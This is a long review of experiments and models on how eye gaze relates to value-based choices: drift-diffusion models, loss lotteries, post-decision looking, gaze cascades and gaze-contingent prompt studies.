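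The table's last row shows the multiplicative model's most striking prediction, that people choosing between two bad options should tend to choose the one they looked at less. This is because discounting the option out of view makes it seem less bad. Suppose the left snack is worth −3 and the right one −4. Looking left gives a drift of −3 + 1.2 = −1.8, towards the right snack. Looking right gives −0.9 + 4 = +3.1, towards the left one. According to Neuroscience News' *What Are You Looking At?* (2018), Krajbich pointed to an older study that had found this with disliked items. Participants in that study saw the items one after another for fixed periods, whereas people usually compare options side by side and decide when to stop.

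Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026) tested the prediction in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, with both options on the screen and no time limit. Participants received $40 for taking part and chose between two lotteries at a time. In some blocks every lottery offered a chance of winning money, and in others each carried a chance of losing some of the $40.

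In the first study, 72 people saw each lottery as a circle of 100 dots. Green dots gave the chance of winning $10 and red dots the chance of losing $10, while white dots stood for no change. People facing losses could look for the circle with more white dots, treating a choice between bad options as one between good options. To avoid this, a second study with 50 people showed the amounts and probabilities as numbers. The team developed its analysis on half of the participants in each study, then repeated it on the other half.

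People tended to choose the lottery they had looked at longer and the one they had looked at last, for losses as well as for gains. Eum and colleagues could not detect a difference between gains and losses in the size of either bias, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the biases are equal. Still, the results clearly contradict the standard aDDM, which predicts that the biases reverse for losses.

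An additive boost would explain the result, since it favours the option in view whether the values are positive or negative. So would multiplication, if people measure value from the worst option available instead of from zero. Eum and colleagues call this range normalisation:

scaled value = (value − lowest value on offer) / (highest value on offer − lowest value on offer)

If the snacks on offer range from −5 to 0, those worth −3 and −4 have scaled values of 0.4 and 0.2. Both scaled values are positive, so discounting the snack a person isn't looking at makes it less attractive, as it does with gains.

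Response times can separate these explanations. In the additive model, they don't depend on overall value. If attention multiplies unscaled values, people should choose faster when losses are larger, because those values are further from zero. With scaled values, they should choose faster when losses are smaller, and in both studies they did. According to the team's regressions, going from a pair of the worst lotteries to a pair of the best would cut response times by about 8% in the first study and 24% in the second. For gains, the first study showed the same pattern, but the second showed no significant effect.

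The team then fitted a model with scaled values, a discount θ and an additive boost η, along with versions that had only the discount or only the boost. The discount-only version fit most people best in the second study. In the first, the best fit for most people was either the boost-only version or the full model. With only the boost, measuring values from the worst option changes nothing, because the model uses the difference between values, and subtracting the same amount from each leaves that difference unchanged. The case for scaled values in the first study therefore rests largely on the fairly small effect on response times. Eum and colleagues also set the reference point at the lowest value instead of estimating it, so people may use a somewhat different one.

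Their estimates of θ depend on what else is in the model. In the first study, θ for gains averaged 0.72 when the model also had a boost but about 0.21 when it did not, even though both estimates came from the same people making the same choices. In the second study, the figures were 0.83 and 0.67. A developer therefore can't take θ from one paper and use it in a different model.

Scaling also makes the meaning of a look depend on what else is available. In the earlier example, the chocolate is worth 3 and the nuts 4, with θ = 0.3. If the values on the shelf range from 0 to 10, the scaled values are 0.3 and 0.4, and the average drift still changes direction when the chocolate gets 63% of the shopper's gaze. If they range from 2 to 6, the scaled values are 0.25 and 0.5, and the chocolate needs 81%. Even with the shopper's exact θ, an assistant would still need the range the shopper had in mind.

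Eum and colleagues suggest that the earlier reversals occurred because people could avoid the bad outcome altogether, which gave them a reason to track whether each value was above or below zero. They propose testing this by giving the same people both avoidable and unavoidable losses. Until then, this is a plausible guess that fits the existing results.

### Gaze and value signals in the brain

If gaze changes how evidence builds up, brain activity that tracks the accumulated evidence should depend on where the person has looked. This is hard to test with functional MRI, which is too slow to follow a choice between snacks that takes only a couple of seconds. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026) made the decision take longer. Participants chose between two lotteries whose prizes were snacks, and learned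 what each contained by watching random draws. Every four to eight seconds, they saw one snack from each lottery for two seconds. They stopped when they were ready to choose, after about six draws on average.

This let the team separate the value of the snacks on the screen from the total built up over earlier draws. They calculated each with and without weighting by gaze. If the left snack was worth 7 and the right one 3, but the person looked left only 30% of the time, the gaze-weighted difference was 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0, because the extra time spent looking right offset the left snack's higher value.

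In the 20 people with usable gaze data, activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a frontal region involved in preparing actions, tracked the gaze-weighted total, even after the team accounted for the unweighted total. This was the most consistent result across their analyses. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex showed a similar signal in only some analyses. The team had also expected gaze to strengthen signals for the snacks currently on the screen in two regions that earlier studies had linked to value. In the main analysis, one region showed no such effect and the other showed the opposite effect.

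People tended to choose the lottery they had looked at more, and this held when the team left out the final draw. So the link was present several seconds before the choice, not only in the last second.

θ averaged 0.77 in this task, which is a much weaker influence of gaze than the 0.3 from the original snack experiment. For the shopper with snacks worth 3 and 4, a θ of 0.77 is just above the limit of 0.75, so looking at the chocolate would slow the drift towards the nuts almost to a stop but never reverse it. Gaze would then matter mostly by making close choices less predictable.

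Shevlin and colleagues conclude that gaze effects on value are part of the decision process, not a by-product of it. The brain data fit that view, but the experiment did not control where participants looked. Participants might have looked more at a lottery they were coming to favour for reasons the snack ratings missed, and brain activity tracking that growing preference would then have correlated with gaze in the same way.

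### Why a good fit does not prove causation

The same problem affects the original experiment, in which the students looked wherever they liked. Krajbich and colleagues thought a causal effect was likely, but wrote that their evidence alone was "not sufficient to establish a causal effect". Controlling for ratings removes only the part of value that the ratings measured, and a student may have wanted chocolate more when choosing than when rating it ten minutes earlier. That passing wish could both hold the student's gaze and decide the choice. In the data, it would look as if gaze had influenced the choice between two equally rated snacks.

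Krajbich and colleagues also tried a model with the causation reversed, in which gaze had no effect on the score, but people looked longer at a snack when the score favoured it. The model reproduced the link between looking time and choice, but only with settings that produced too many fixations. This counts against the version they tried, but they described the comparison as exploratory, and another rule for when the eyes move on might do better. The model of post-decision gaze also assumes that looking doesn't influence choice, but it predicts a weaker link between looking time and choice than the data show.

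That model would also explain why Eum and colleagues found no reversal, since people would look at the option they had chosen whether it was a gain or a loss. Eum and colleagues reply that they found a bias in looking time over the whole trial, not only at the end. But that total includes the end, so their argument would be stronger if the bias remained after removing the last second or so. Their participants also looked longer at lotteries with a higher expected value, which suggests that value also drew gaze.

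If value or a finished decision draws gaze, a model that allows only for gaze influencing choice will treat the whole association between them as influence. Fitting such a model to the looks recorded on each trial may then give an estimate of θ that is too low. An assistant that used this θ to correct for gaze would overcorrect. If the shopper looked at the chocolate and then took it, the assistant would attribute the choice to the look and mark down a snack the shopper really did want.

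## Gaze as a sign of value or of a choice already made

The attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) treats gaze as a cause of choice. But people may instead look at an option because they already value it, or because they have already chosen it. In the first case, an assistant could learn something from their gaze before they choose.

### Valuable options catch the eye

When Krajbich and colleagues had students choose between snacks, the students looked first at the higher-rated snack only about half the time. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) reports a stronger effect of value on gaze. Participants chose between coloured, tilted rectangles that stood for gambles. The colour showed how much they could win, from 2 to 12 Swiss francs, and the tilt showed the probability of winning. On some trials a third rectangle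 also appeared, and after a tenth of a second a coloured frame marked it as unavailable. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to pick the better of the other two.

The team tracked the eyes of 23 people. Participants spent a larger share of their looking time on rectangles that were worth more, even the one they couldn't have. When that rectangle was valuable, they picked the best available option less often, and the extra time they spent looking at it statistically accounted for the whole drop in accuracy.

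People were also more likely to look first at valuable rectangles, even after the team controlled for which one each person eventually chose. This is hard to explain if people look at things only because they have chosen them. The colours themselves don't easily explain it either, because the colours that stood for large prizes differed between participants. Psychologists call this effect value-based attentional capture.

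One possible reason the snacks did not have the same effect is that people can see a colour from the corner of the eye but may have to look directly at a snack to recognise it. People choosing between the rectangles were also under severe time pressure, which Gluth and colleagues think encouraged them to rely on quick associations between colours and rewards. In another of their experiments, people with 1.5 seconds to decide picked the unavailable rectangle on 5.8% of trials, compared with 0.9% for people with 6 seconds.

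So a shopper's first look may reveal something about value if the snacks have familiar, distinctive wrappers. But the shopper may also glance at a favourite chocolate without intending to buy it, just as participants looked at a rectangle they had no reason to choose.

### Looking where information would help most

People may also look at an option to find out more about it. Two models published in 2021, one by Callaway and colleagues and the other by Jang and colleagues, are based on this idea. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* compares both with data on snack choices. In these models, a shopper starts with a guess about the value of each snack and improves it by looking. Looking takes time, so the shopper looks wherever more evidence would most improve the choice, and stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the delay. Looking at a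 snack gives the shopper more evidence about it in Callaway's model and better evidence in Jang's.

This doesn't yet explain why people tend to choose what they look at longer, since more evidence could just as well reveal that a snack is bad. Both models therefore assume that people start out underestimating the options. The standard formula for combining a guess with evidence shows why this matters:

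estimate = (k × m + n × v) / (k + n)

m is the starting guess, v is the true value, n is the number of pieces of evidence, and k is how many pieces of evidence the guess counts for. The formula gives the average estimate, leaving out noise. Suppose both snacks are worth 4 and the shopper starts with a guess of 0 that counts for two pieces of evidence. Six pieces of evidence about the chocolate bring its estimate to 24 / 8 = 3, while three about the nuts bring theirs to 12 / 5 = 2.4. The chocolate seems better only because the shopper has looked at it more. If the starting guess had been 4, both estimates would be 4, however long the shopper looked at either snack.

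In these models, then, a look shows that the shopper is still unsure about a snack and that the uncertainty matters to the choice. It doesn't show that the shopper wants the snack, so an assistant that counted every long look as a sign of liking would confuse uncertainty with liking.

### Gaze follows the goal

In most experiments people pick the option they want, so the valuable option is also the one they need to find. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) separated an option's value from its relevance to the person's goal in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*. Thirty-one hungry people first bid between £0 and £3 for each of 60 snacks, then saw the snacks in pairs. In some blocks they picked the snack they would prefer to eat, and in others the one they would prefer to avoid, knowing they would be left with the other.

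People looked longer at the snack they had bid more for when choosing which to eat, and at the one they had bid less for when choosing which to avoid. In both cases, they tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer. The same reversal appeared when 32 other people compared circles of dots. They looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked which had more, and at the other circle when asked which had fewer.

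One possible reason is that people look at the option they have already decided to select. To test this, Sepulveda and colleagues removed the last two fixations of each trial. They removed two because the last one usually lands on the selected option, which makes the one before it likely to land on the other. The pattern remained, so the goal must have affected where people looked while they were still deciding, unless they often made up their minds long before they responded.

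Value may still affect the first look. Kovach and colleagues, who also asked people to keep or discard items, found that early gaze favoured the more valuable item in both tasks. Sepulveda and colleagues found no such early preference. They suggest this is because their display showed only the snack a person was looking at, so nothing at the edge of vision could attract the eyes. This fits the results with coloured rectangles, which people could see without looking directly at them.

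Sepulveda and colleagues give a mathematical reason to look closely at a bad snack when the aim is to get rid of it. Suppose a shopper has a first impression of five snacks and time to look again at one. The researchers prove that if the aim is to pick the best, it is most useful to look again at one of the current top two, because learning that the fourth-ranked snack is really worse than the fifth wouldn't change the choice. If the aim is to throw one out, it is most useful to look again at one of the bottom two.

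With only two snacks, however, a second look at either is equally useful, so the proof alone doesn't explain the experiment. The team suggests that people carry over a habit that helps them choose from larger sets and does no harm with pairs, but they have not tested this with larger sets.

An assistant needs to know what a person is trying to do before it can interpret their gaze. Someone clearing photos from a phone may look longest at the ones they are about to delete.

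### The gaze cascade

In 2003 Shimojo and colleagues reported that people choosing freely between two faces shift their gaze, late in the decision, towards the one they are about to choose. This shift is called a gaze cascade. Mullett and Stewart (2016), in *Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice*, describe similar shifts across several kinds of decision. The shifts start slowly and then speed up until, 60–90% of the time, people are looking at the option they will choose.

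Shimojo and colleagues explained the cascade as a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like, and looking at it makes them like it more. A small early lead for one option therefore grows until the person chooses it. They also found that people were more likely to prefer a face they had been shown for longer, which supports the claim that looking increases liking.

Mullett and Stewart tested whether a loop is needed to produce the cascade. They simulated people who looked at two options at random, with each look adding one unit of evidence for the option in view. In one version, the simulated person chose as soon as one option was far enough ahead of the other. This version produced a cascade even though liking had no effect on gaze.

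A small example shows how this works. Suppose the shopper looks at the chocolate or the nuts with equal probability each time, and takes whichever gets four looks ahead. This takes 16 looks on average. Now consider only the trips on which the shopper took the chocolate, and count back from the end:

- The last look was at the chocolate on every trip, because it raised the lead from three to four.
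- The look before it was also at the chocolate on every trip. The lead was three after that look, and it can't have fallen from four, since the shopper would already have chosen.
- The third-last and fourth-last looks were each at the chocolate on 75% of trips.
- The fifth-last look was at the chocolate on 64% of trips that lasted that long.

Further back, the figure approaches 50%. The cascade appears because we count back from the moment when the chocolate got far enough ahead, which it could only do through a run of looks in its favour.

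The result depends on the stopping rule. In another version, a simulated person chose an option as soon as it had collected a fixed number of looks, however many the other had. If a trial ended after 11 looks, 10 of them at the winner, the last look had to be at the winner, but the one look at the loser could have come at any earlier point. Each of the first 10 looks therefore had a 90% chance of being at the winner. Averaged over trials, the bias toward the winner was fairly steady and then jumped suddenly at the end, unlike real gaze. When Mullett and Stewart added a feedback loop to their simulations, the predictions got worse.

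So the cascade is not evidence for a loop, although these simulations still assume that gaze influences choice, because every look adds evidence. Mullett and Stewart think the cascade reflects deliberation, not just preparation to respond. They point out that it still occurs when people have to look away from the pictures to respond, and even when the screen goes blank. But people could also look at the picture they chose, or at where it had been, between deciding and responding. These findings therefore count against the idea that people look left only to help them press the left button, but don't show that people were still deciding.

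### Two predictions that fail

Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen tested the aDDM against data from six food-choice studies with 222 participants in total and reported failures of the model. Krajbich was also the first author of the 2010 paper that introduced it.

They first tested the last-fixation bias. In the aDDM, gaze multiplies value, so this bias should be stronger when people like both snacks a lot. In the four studies with public data on the last look, the bias either weakened or did not change significantly as the combined rating of the two snacks rose.

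The second test compared choices that agreed with people's earlier ratings with choices that went against them. If gaze influences choice, the chosen snack should have a bigger advantage in looking time when people go against their ratings, because it takes more looking time to make them choose a snack they rated lower. Suppose a shopper values the chocolate at 2 and the nuts at 5, and looks at the chocolate 80% of the time on half of all trips and 20% of the time on the other half. With the fitted values from the original snack experiment, the shopper takes the chocolate on 38% of the first kind of trip and 3% of the second. The chocolate gets an average of 75% of the shopper's gaze on trips when it is chosen, while the nuts get an average of 57% on trips when they are chosen.

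Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the six studies, or in either of the two tasks from Sepulveda and colleagues when analysed separately. The aDDM, which multiplies values according to gaze, had predicted a difference. So had a version in which gaze adds a fixed boost, and Callaway's model. For choices that took about 1.5 seconds, Jang's model wrongly predicted that people would tend to pick the snack they had looked at less.

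However, the aDDM predicts the difference only if value has no effect on how long people look. If people also look longer at what they like, they spend extra time looking at the higher-rated snack when they choose it, which could hide the difference. The rectangle experiments show that value can draw gaze, although the effect was weak in the original snack data.

### Looking after deciding

In Zylberberg and colleagues' own model, gaze has no effect on the decision. The score moves as in the ordinary drift-diffusion model, except that the noise is larger when the ratings are higher:

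noise variance = 1 + γ × (r_L + r_R)

The constant γ sets how fast the noise grows. Once the score reaches a bound, the person has decided, and the eyes and the hand respond separately. Here is how one trip might go:

1. The shopper sees the snacks, and evidence starts to build up 0.3 seconds later.
2. After 2 seconds, the score reaches the chocolate's bound. At this moment, the shopper is equally likely to be looking at either snack.
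3. At 2.35 seconds, the shopper's eyes move to the chocolate, or stay there if they are on it already.
4. At 2.5 seconds, the shopper's hand responds.

The delays vary from trip to trip. The eyes take 0.35 seconds on average. They are usually faster than the hand, so the shopper is looking at the chocolate when the hand responds. Sometimes the hand is faster, and the last recorded look is at the snack the shopper didn't choose.

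This is enough to produce the last-fixation bias. It also produces a gaze cascade, even though each trip has at most one sudden eye movement after the decision. These movements happen at different times before the response, so averaging over many trips turns them into a smooth rise. Mullett and Stewart had noticed in their data that the cascade starts at the same point before the response however long people deliberate. That makes sense if the cascade depends on the delays after a decision, which don't depend on how hard the decision was.

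The model also passes both tests that the aDDM failed. In the model, people look at the chosen snack at the end whether they like both snacks or neither, so the last-fixation bias doesn't grow with overall value. They also do this whether or not the choice matches their ratings, so the extra looking time is about the same for both kinds of choice.

If people look towards a snack because they have already chosen it, and their eyes sometimes move later than their hand, their gaze should keep shifting towards that snack after the keypress. Zylberberg and colleagues tested this and found that most participants did look at the chosen snack more in the 200 milliseconds after the keypress than in the 200 milliseconds before. A model in which gaze only influences choice would need an extra assumption to explain this, such as that people keep evaluating the snacks after responding.

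The experiment may have encouraged these late looks. In this kind of task, the snack people reject usually disappears as soon as they press the key, so they may move their eyes to the one that will remain. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest making the chosen snack disappear instead. People also have ordinary reasons to look at something after choosing it. They need to see a snack to reach for it, and they may look at it to anticipate the taste or check that they made the right choice.

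In the reviews published with *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, one reviewer raised the harder objection that the model's delays between decision and movement are too long to be just the time needed to move. Monkeys trained to report decisions with their eyes move them about 0.1 seconds after the brain signal reaches its threshold, while the model's delay for the eyes is 0.35 seconds. The reviewer also put the model's delays for the hand at about twice the known time for a button press. People may therefore still be deciding during part of the time that the model treats as after the decision.

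Zylberberg and colleagues accept that the delays are long. They chose the eye delay to make the size of the model's gaze effects match the data, so that match is not evidence for the model. They also showed that the overall pattern doesn't depend on this choice, since other delays changed only the size of the effects. That result doesn't show when people decided, which we need to know to tell whether a late look could still have influenced them.

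The assumption about noise is also open to question. Without it, the model can't explain why people choose faster between snacks they like. But noisier evidence should also make choices less accurate, and Zylberberg and colleagues cite findings that people choose faster and more accurately when the options are better. They suggest that people may put more effort into such choices, which would offset the noise.

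### What the post-decision model misses

The link between looking time and choice is weaker in this model than in the data. The first look is especially revealing because it often comes well before the decision. Zylberberg and colleagues grouped trials by how many times the person looked at a snack. For trials with two or more looks, the model predicted no link between the length of the first look and the choice. In the data, when there were two or three looks, people were significantly more likely to choose the snack they looked at first if that first look was longer. With four or five looks, the link was not significant.

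This effect is modest, but a model in which gaze only follows the decision can't explain it. It could mean that gaze influences choice. It could also mean that people look longer at a snack they already find appealing, which the model doesn't account for. An early look would mislead an assistant in the first case and be useful to it in the second, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

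In the model, people look more at a snack they are rejecting because their eyes go to whatever they have selected. But Sepulveda and colleagues still found the pattern after excluding the last two fixations. Zylberberg and colleagues don't rule out that the goal also affects gaze earlier.

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* concludes that gaze reflects processes both during and after the decision. The *eLife* editors who assessed the paper go further and say that the link between attention and choice forms largely after the decision. That claim is too strong given what the model misses.

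### Attempts to combine the explanations

Zylberberg and colleagues tested a hybrid model in which gaze influences the score until the score reaches a bound, then follows the choice. The hybrid did better than the aDDM on the last-fixation test, though in their discussion they still count that test among its failures. It also wrongly predicted that the extra looking at the chosen snack would be greater when people chose against their ratings, and it predicted too weak a link between first looks and choices. Letting the drift vary at random from trial to trial didn't solve these problems.

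A model that includes value-based looking might do better. A reviewer from the same group as Gluth reported that a newer model from that group passes the second test, although it still predicts that the last-fixation bias rises slightly with overall value. Zylberberg and colleagues tried their own version of this model on the snack data, and it failed the second test, as the aDDM had. They think it might fit all the findings if the length of each look depended on value, but they left that for another study.

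The aDDM may also have failed the second test because the ratings were inaccurate. Someone who rated the nuts higher but wanted the chocolate by the time they chose would seem to go against their preference when they were following it. Such errors could matter a lot, because choices against the ratings are fairly rare. Suppose people go against what they really want on 10% of trials, and their ratings independently put the snacks in the wrong order on 15%. About 22% of choices will then seem to go against the ratings, as in the original snack experiment, but 61% of those will be choices people wanted to make.

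In the earlier example, the chosen snack got 75% of the gaze when the shopper chose against value and 57% otherwise. With this many mistaken labels, the figures would be about 64% and 57%, so the predicted difference would fall from 18 percentage points to 7 and be much easier to miss.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested one version of this idea by adding random noise to the value of each snack on each trial. This version fitted the data no better than their other variants. They still think noisy ratings may explain part of the mismatch, especially if people consider different features when rating a snack than when choosing one. A shopper might rate the chocolate on its taste but later choose between it and the nuts based on which is more filling. A long look at the lower-rated snack could then be a better guide than its rating to what the shopper wants now.

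## What happens to choices when gaze is manipulated

Recordings of people looking wherever they like can't show whether gaze influences choice, so experimenters pick one of two options at random as a target and try to get people to look at it longer, first or last. People then choose the target more than half the time, which shows that the manipulation influences them, but the effect is much smaller than recordings of free gaze would suggest.

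### The size of the effect

Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, combined experiments that manipulated attention while people chose between two options. The results depended on the method:

| What the experimenters controlled | How often people chose the target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3% to 56.0% |
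| Last fixation | 53.2% | 51.8% to 54.7% |
| First fixation | 50.7% | 49.7% to 51.6% |

Controlling viewing time or the last fixation had a small effect on choices, while controlling the first fixation had no effect distinguishable from chance. The researchers found signs of slight publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results, and correcting for it lowered the estimates a little.

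The link between where people look last and what they choose is much stronger when they control their own gaze. In *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, people chose the option they had looked at last on 72% of trials. That is 22 percentage points above chance, compared with about 3 points when experimenters control where people look last.

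There is a similar gap for viewing time. In the original snack experiment, the best-fitting attention discount (θ) was 0.3, or 70% off the snack out of view. Suppose a shopper values the chocolate and the nuts at 4 each, and sees the chocolate for two seconds and the nuts for one. With the fitted values from that experiment, each second of looking at the chocolate moves the score towards it by an average of

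0.0002 × (4 − 0.3 × 4) × 1,000 = 0.56

and the second spent on the nuts moves the score back by the same amount. After three seconds, the chocolate is ahead by 0.56 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.10 from noise. If the shopper takes whichever snack is ahead, that will be the chocolate about 70% of the time. To bring this down to 54% without changing anything else, θ would have to be about 0.86, a discount of 14%.

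This comparison is rough because it ignores the bounds, and because the experiments in the meta-analysis used different options and viewing times. But it shows how much the predictions of a model fitted to free gaze can differ from the results of manipulating gaze.

One likely reason for the gap is post-decision gaze. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* shows that it could produce the last-fixation bias by itself. The manipulations are also imperfect, and they have little effect when someone strongly prefers one option. So we can't divide 3 by 22 and conclude that gaze causes a seventh of the link.

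### Longer exposure

The simplest method is to show one option for longer than the other. Shimojo and colleagues used it to get their result with faces, and Armel, Beaumel and Rangel found a similar effect with foods in 2008. Since the experimenter sets the viewing times, neither a participant's preferences nor a decision they have already made can determine them.

One drawback of showing one option for longer is that participants may notice, guess what the experimenter expects and choose accordingly. Viewing options on a fixed schedule is also unlike ordinary shopping.

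### The first look

Looking at an option first gives it an early advantage, but people usually look at the other option next, which can offset that advantage. This may be why controlling the first fixation has so little effect on choices on average.

A first look may matter more if it leads to more looking overall. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option’s Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues asked 61 people to choose between two flickering fields of dots. Just before the fields appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. Participants knew that its position was unrelated to which field was better. When it flashed on one side, they still tended to look there first, and they chose the field on that side more often. But they also spent more of the trial looking at that field, so the effect may not have come from the first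 look alone.

Monkeys also show a first-look bias. In *Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions*, the options stayed hidden until a monkey began to move its eyes, so their value could not guide the first look. The monkeys still favoured the option they looked at first, as if it were worth about half a drop of juice more. However, because the monkeys decided where to look first, a momentary preference for the left could have affected both the first look and the choice.

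### Moral judgements and discarded trials

A gaze-contingent prompt uses people's eye movements to time when they have to choose, without changing the options. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) played participants statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable". Two answers then appeared on a screen, here "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer had secretly picked one at random as the target. Once participants had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the answers disappeared and the computer prompted them to choose. If they hadn't met both thresholds after three seconds, the computer prompted them anyway.

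In the main experiment, 20 people chose the target on 58.2% of trials. In interviews afterwards, none reported noticing a connection between their gaze and the prompts.

But the 58.2% excludes trials that timed out, which were 15.8% of the total. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) argued that excluding them could make an effect appear where there was none. Someone who already favours the other answer may keep looking at it and never look at the target for the required 750 milliseconds. Discarding time-outs therefore removes many of the trials in which people would have rejected the target anyway.

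Suppose the prompt has no effect on anyone, and people favour the target on 50 of 100 trials. The prompt appears on 45 of those 50 trials and on 32 of the 50 where they favour the other answer. People then choose the target on 45 of the 77 trials with a prompt, or 58%, even though they choose it on half of all trials.

When Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and kept the time-outs, the effect on moral judgements disappeared, although they found an effect on some perceptual judgements. Pärnamets and colleagues had also reported a result for all trials, 53.8%, which was lower than 58.2% but still significantly above chance. On the trials they had discarded, people chose the answer they had looked at longer 80% of the time, which suggests that many had already settled on a favourite.

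Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that the statements explained why the two teams' results differed. Newell and Le Pelley had reused the original statements with a different population, whose opinions may have been too firm for a prompt to shift. Falandays and Spivey therefore tested statements in a survey, kept 36 that divided people fairly evenly, and ran the experiment with 56 students.

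Without time-outs, the students chose the target on 62.67% of trials. But 23.59% of trials timed out, and on those the students chose the target only 20.18% of the time. Combining the two groups of trials gives

0.7641 × 62.67% + 0.2359 × 20.18% = 47.89% + 4.76% = 52.65%

The paper reports 52.3%. The small difference is probably because the paper averages the participants' individual percentages, and some participants had more time-outs than others. With either figure, the apparent effect falls from almost 13 percentage points to between 2 and 3.

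The result was statistically significant in a simple test of the participants' averages (p = 0.007), but not in one that also allowed for differences between statements (p = 0.087). On its own, the experiment is weak evidence that prompts affect moral judgements, though its result is close to the 53.2% in the meta-analysis.

Drug trials face a similar problem. Counting only the patients who finished the treatment would leave out those who stopped because it wasn't working, so researchers also compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo. Keeping the time-outs does the same for prompts. It dilutes the effect only slightly here, even though some trials never had a gaze-triggered prompt. If the whole 2.3 points came from the 76% of trials with such a prompt, the effect on those trials would be 3 points.

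Discarding time-outs can also exaggerate a real effect. In *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021) simulated the experiment with a version of the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) in which θ was 0.5 and both answers were equally attractive. The simulated participants chose the target 79.7% of the time when time-outs were excluded and 56.1% when they were included. Gaze did influence their choices, but about four-fifths of the apparent effect came from discarding trials.

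### Prompts and risk

Le Pelley and Newell kept every trial in their 2026 experiments on risk. Participants chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. A fully coloured ring around the sure option and a half-coloured ring around the gamble made the odds easy to see. The prompts followed the same rule as in the moral experiments.

The computer adjusted the offers to find the point at which each person was indifferent between the gamble and the sure points. It did this separately for trials on which the gamble was the target and trials on which the sure option was. If a participant took the sure points, the next offer of that kind had fewer sure points and a larger prize for the gamble, and if the participant gambled, it had more sure points and a smaller prize. The changes started at 10 points and shrank to 1.

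On average, people treated a sure 100 points as equal to a 50% chance of 266 points when the prompts favoured the gamble, and to a 50% chance of 283 when they favoured the sure option. These gambles are worth 133 and 141.5 points on average, so people wanted 33 extra points to take the risk in the first case and 41.5 in the second. The prompts therefore changed the extra amount people wanted by roughly a quarter, even though the prizes differed by only 17 points.

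The researchers tested 217 people and excluded nine who often chose the worse option when one was clearly better. The rest picked the better option on more than 95% of these easy trials, so they had understood the offers and weren't just picking whatever they had seen last. Earlier experiments on prompts and gambling had used more complicated offers in tables. Their participants may have favoured the target because the prompt came before they had finished reading the other offer.

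In the second experiment, 46 of the 147 people in the analysis reached exactly the same point under both kinds of prompt. Le Pelley and Newell suspect these people remembered where they had ended up the first time and aimed for it again. The effect remained when the researchers excluded them.

### Looking more recently without looking longer

Over all trials, participants looked at the target for about 745 milliseconds and at the other option for 920 to 935. In trials where their gaze triggered the prompt, the times were about equal. The prompts therefore did not work by making people look at the target longer, but participants were looking at the target at the end of about 88% of all trials.

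This happens because the rule for triggering the prompt ends a trial soon after people have looked at the target for 750 milliseconds, but they can look at the other option for much longer before that. So the rule mainly ensures that people look at the target last.

These times rule out two explanations of the effect, because both require people to look longer at the target. One is mere exposure, the idea that people come to like something more the longer they look at it. The other is Shimojo and colleagues' feedback loop between liking and looking.

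The basic aDDM doesn't explain the effect either. In that model, equally long looks at equally good options cancel out, regardless of which came last. The extra time on the other option should have made people slightly less likely to choose the target. Le Pelley and Newell suggest that evidence for the option people looked at last keeps building up after the options disappear. They couldn't check whether people kept looking at where that option had been, because they stopped recording gaze when the prompt appeared.

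Another experiment suggests that gaze can still reflect people's choices after the options have gone. In *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, two shapes disappeared while participants were looking at one of them, the target. About half a second before participants responded, their eyes began to shift towards where their chosen shape had been. But they did not choose the target more often than the other shape, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence keeps building up for whatever people looked at last.

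Another possibility is that older evidence fades, so the latest look counts most. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested this because the last fixation predicted moral choices better than the difference in looking time did. A model with fading evidence would fit both sets of results without assuming that anything happens after the options disappear.

### Does a prompt test gaze or timing?

All these explanations assume that looking at the target makes people favour it. But a prompt could also work by catching people at a moment when they happen to favour the target. Falandays and colleagues give the example of a woman who has given up veal for moral reasons but is hesitating between veal and chicken. The waiter asks for her order when her eyes have just settled on the veal, and she orders it. If he had asked a second or two later, she might have ordered the chicken.

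Her look at the veal may have strengthened the temptation, or it may only have shown that she was leaning toward ordering it at that moment. In the second case, the waiter's timing affected her choice, but her gaze didn't.

Suppose three coin flips determine which snack a shopper takes. Heads counts for the chocolate and tails for the nuts, and the shopper looks at whichever snack is ahead. Looking has no effect on the flips. Without any prompts, the shopper takes each snack half the time.

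An assistant now asks for a decision whenever the shopper looks at the chocolate. Half the time, the first flip is heads, so the shopper looks at the chocolate and takes it when the assistant asks. The other half of the time, the nuts are ahead, and the shopper takes the chocolate only if the next two flips are both heads, which happens a quarter of the time. In total, the shopper takes the chocolate on

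50% + 50% × 25% = 62.5%

of trips. This counts every trip, so keeping the time-outs would not remove the effect. The timing of the prompt has changed the outcome, although gaze did nothing except reveal which snack was ahead.

Prompt experiments therefore show that someone who can see where people are looking can influence what they choose, but not that looking makes an option more attractive. To show that, researchers need an experiment in which the person's own decision doesn't determine when they see each option.

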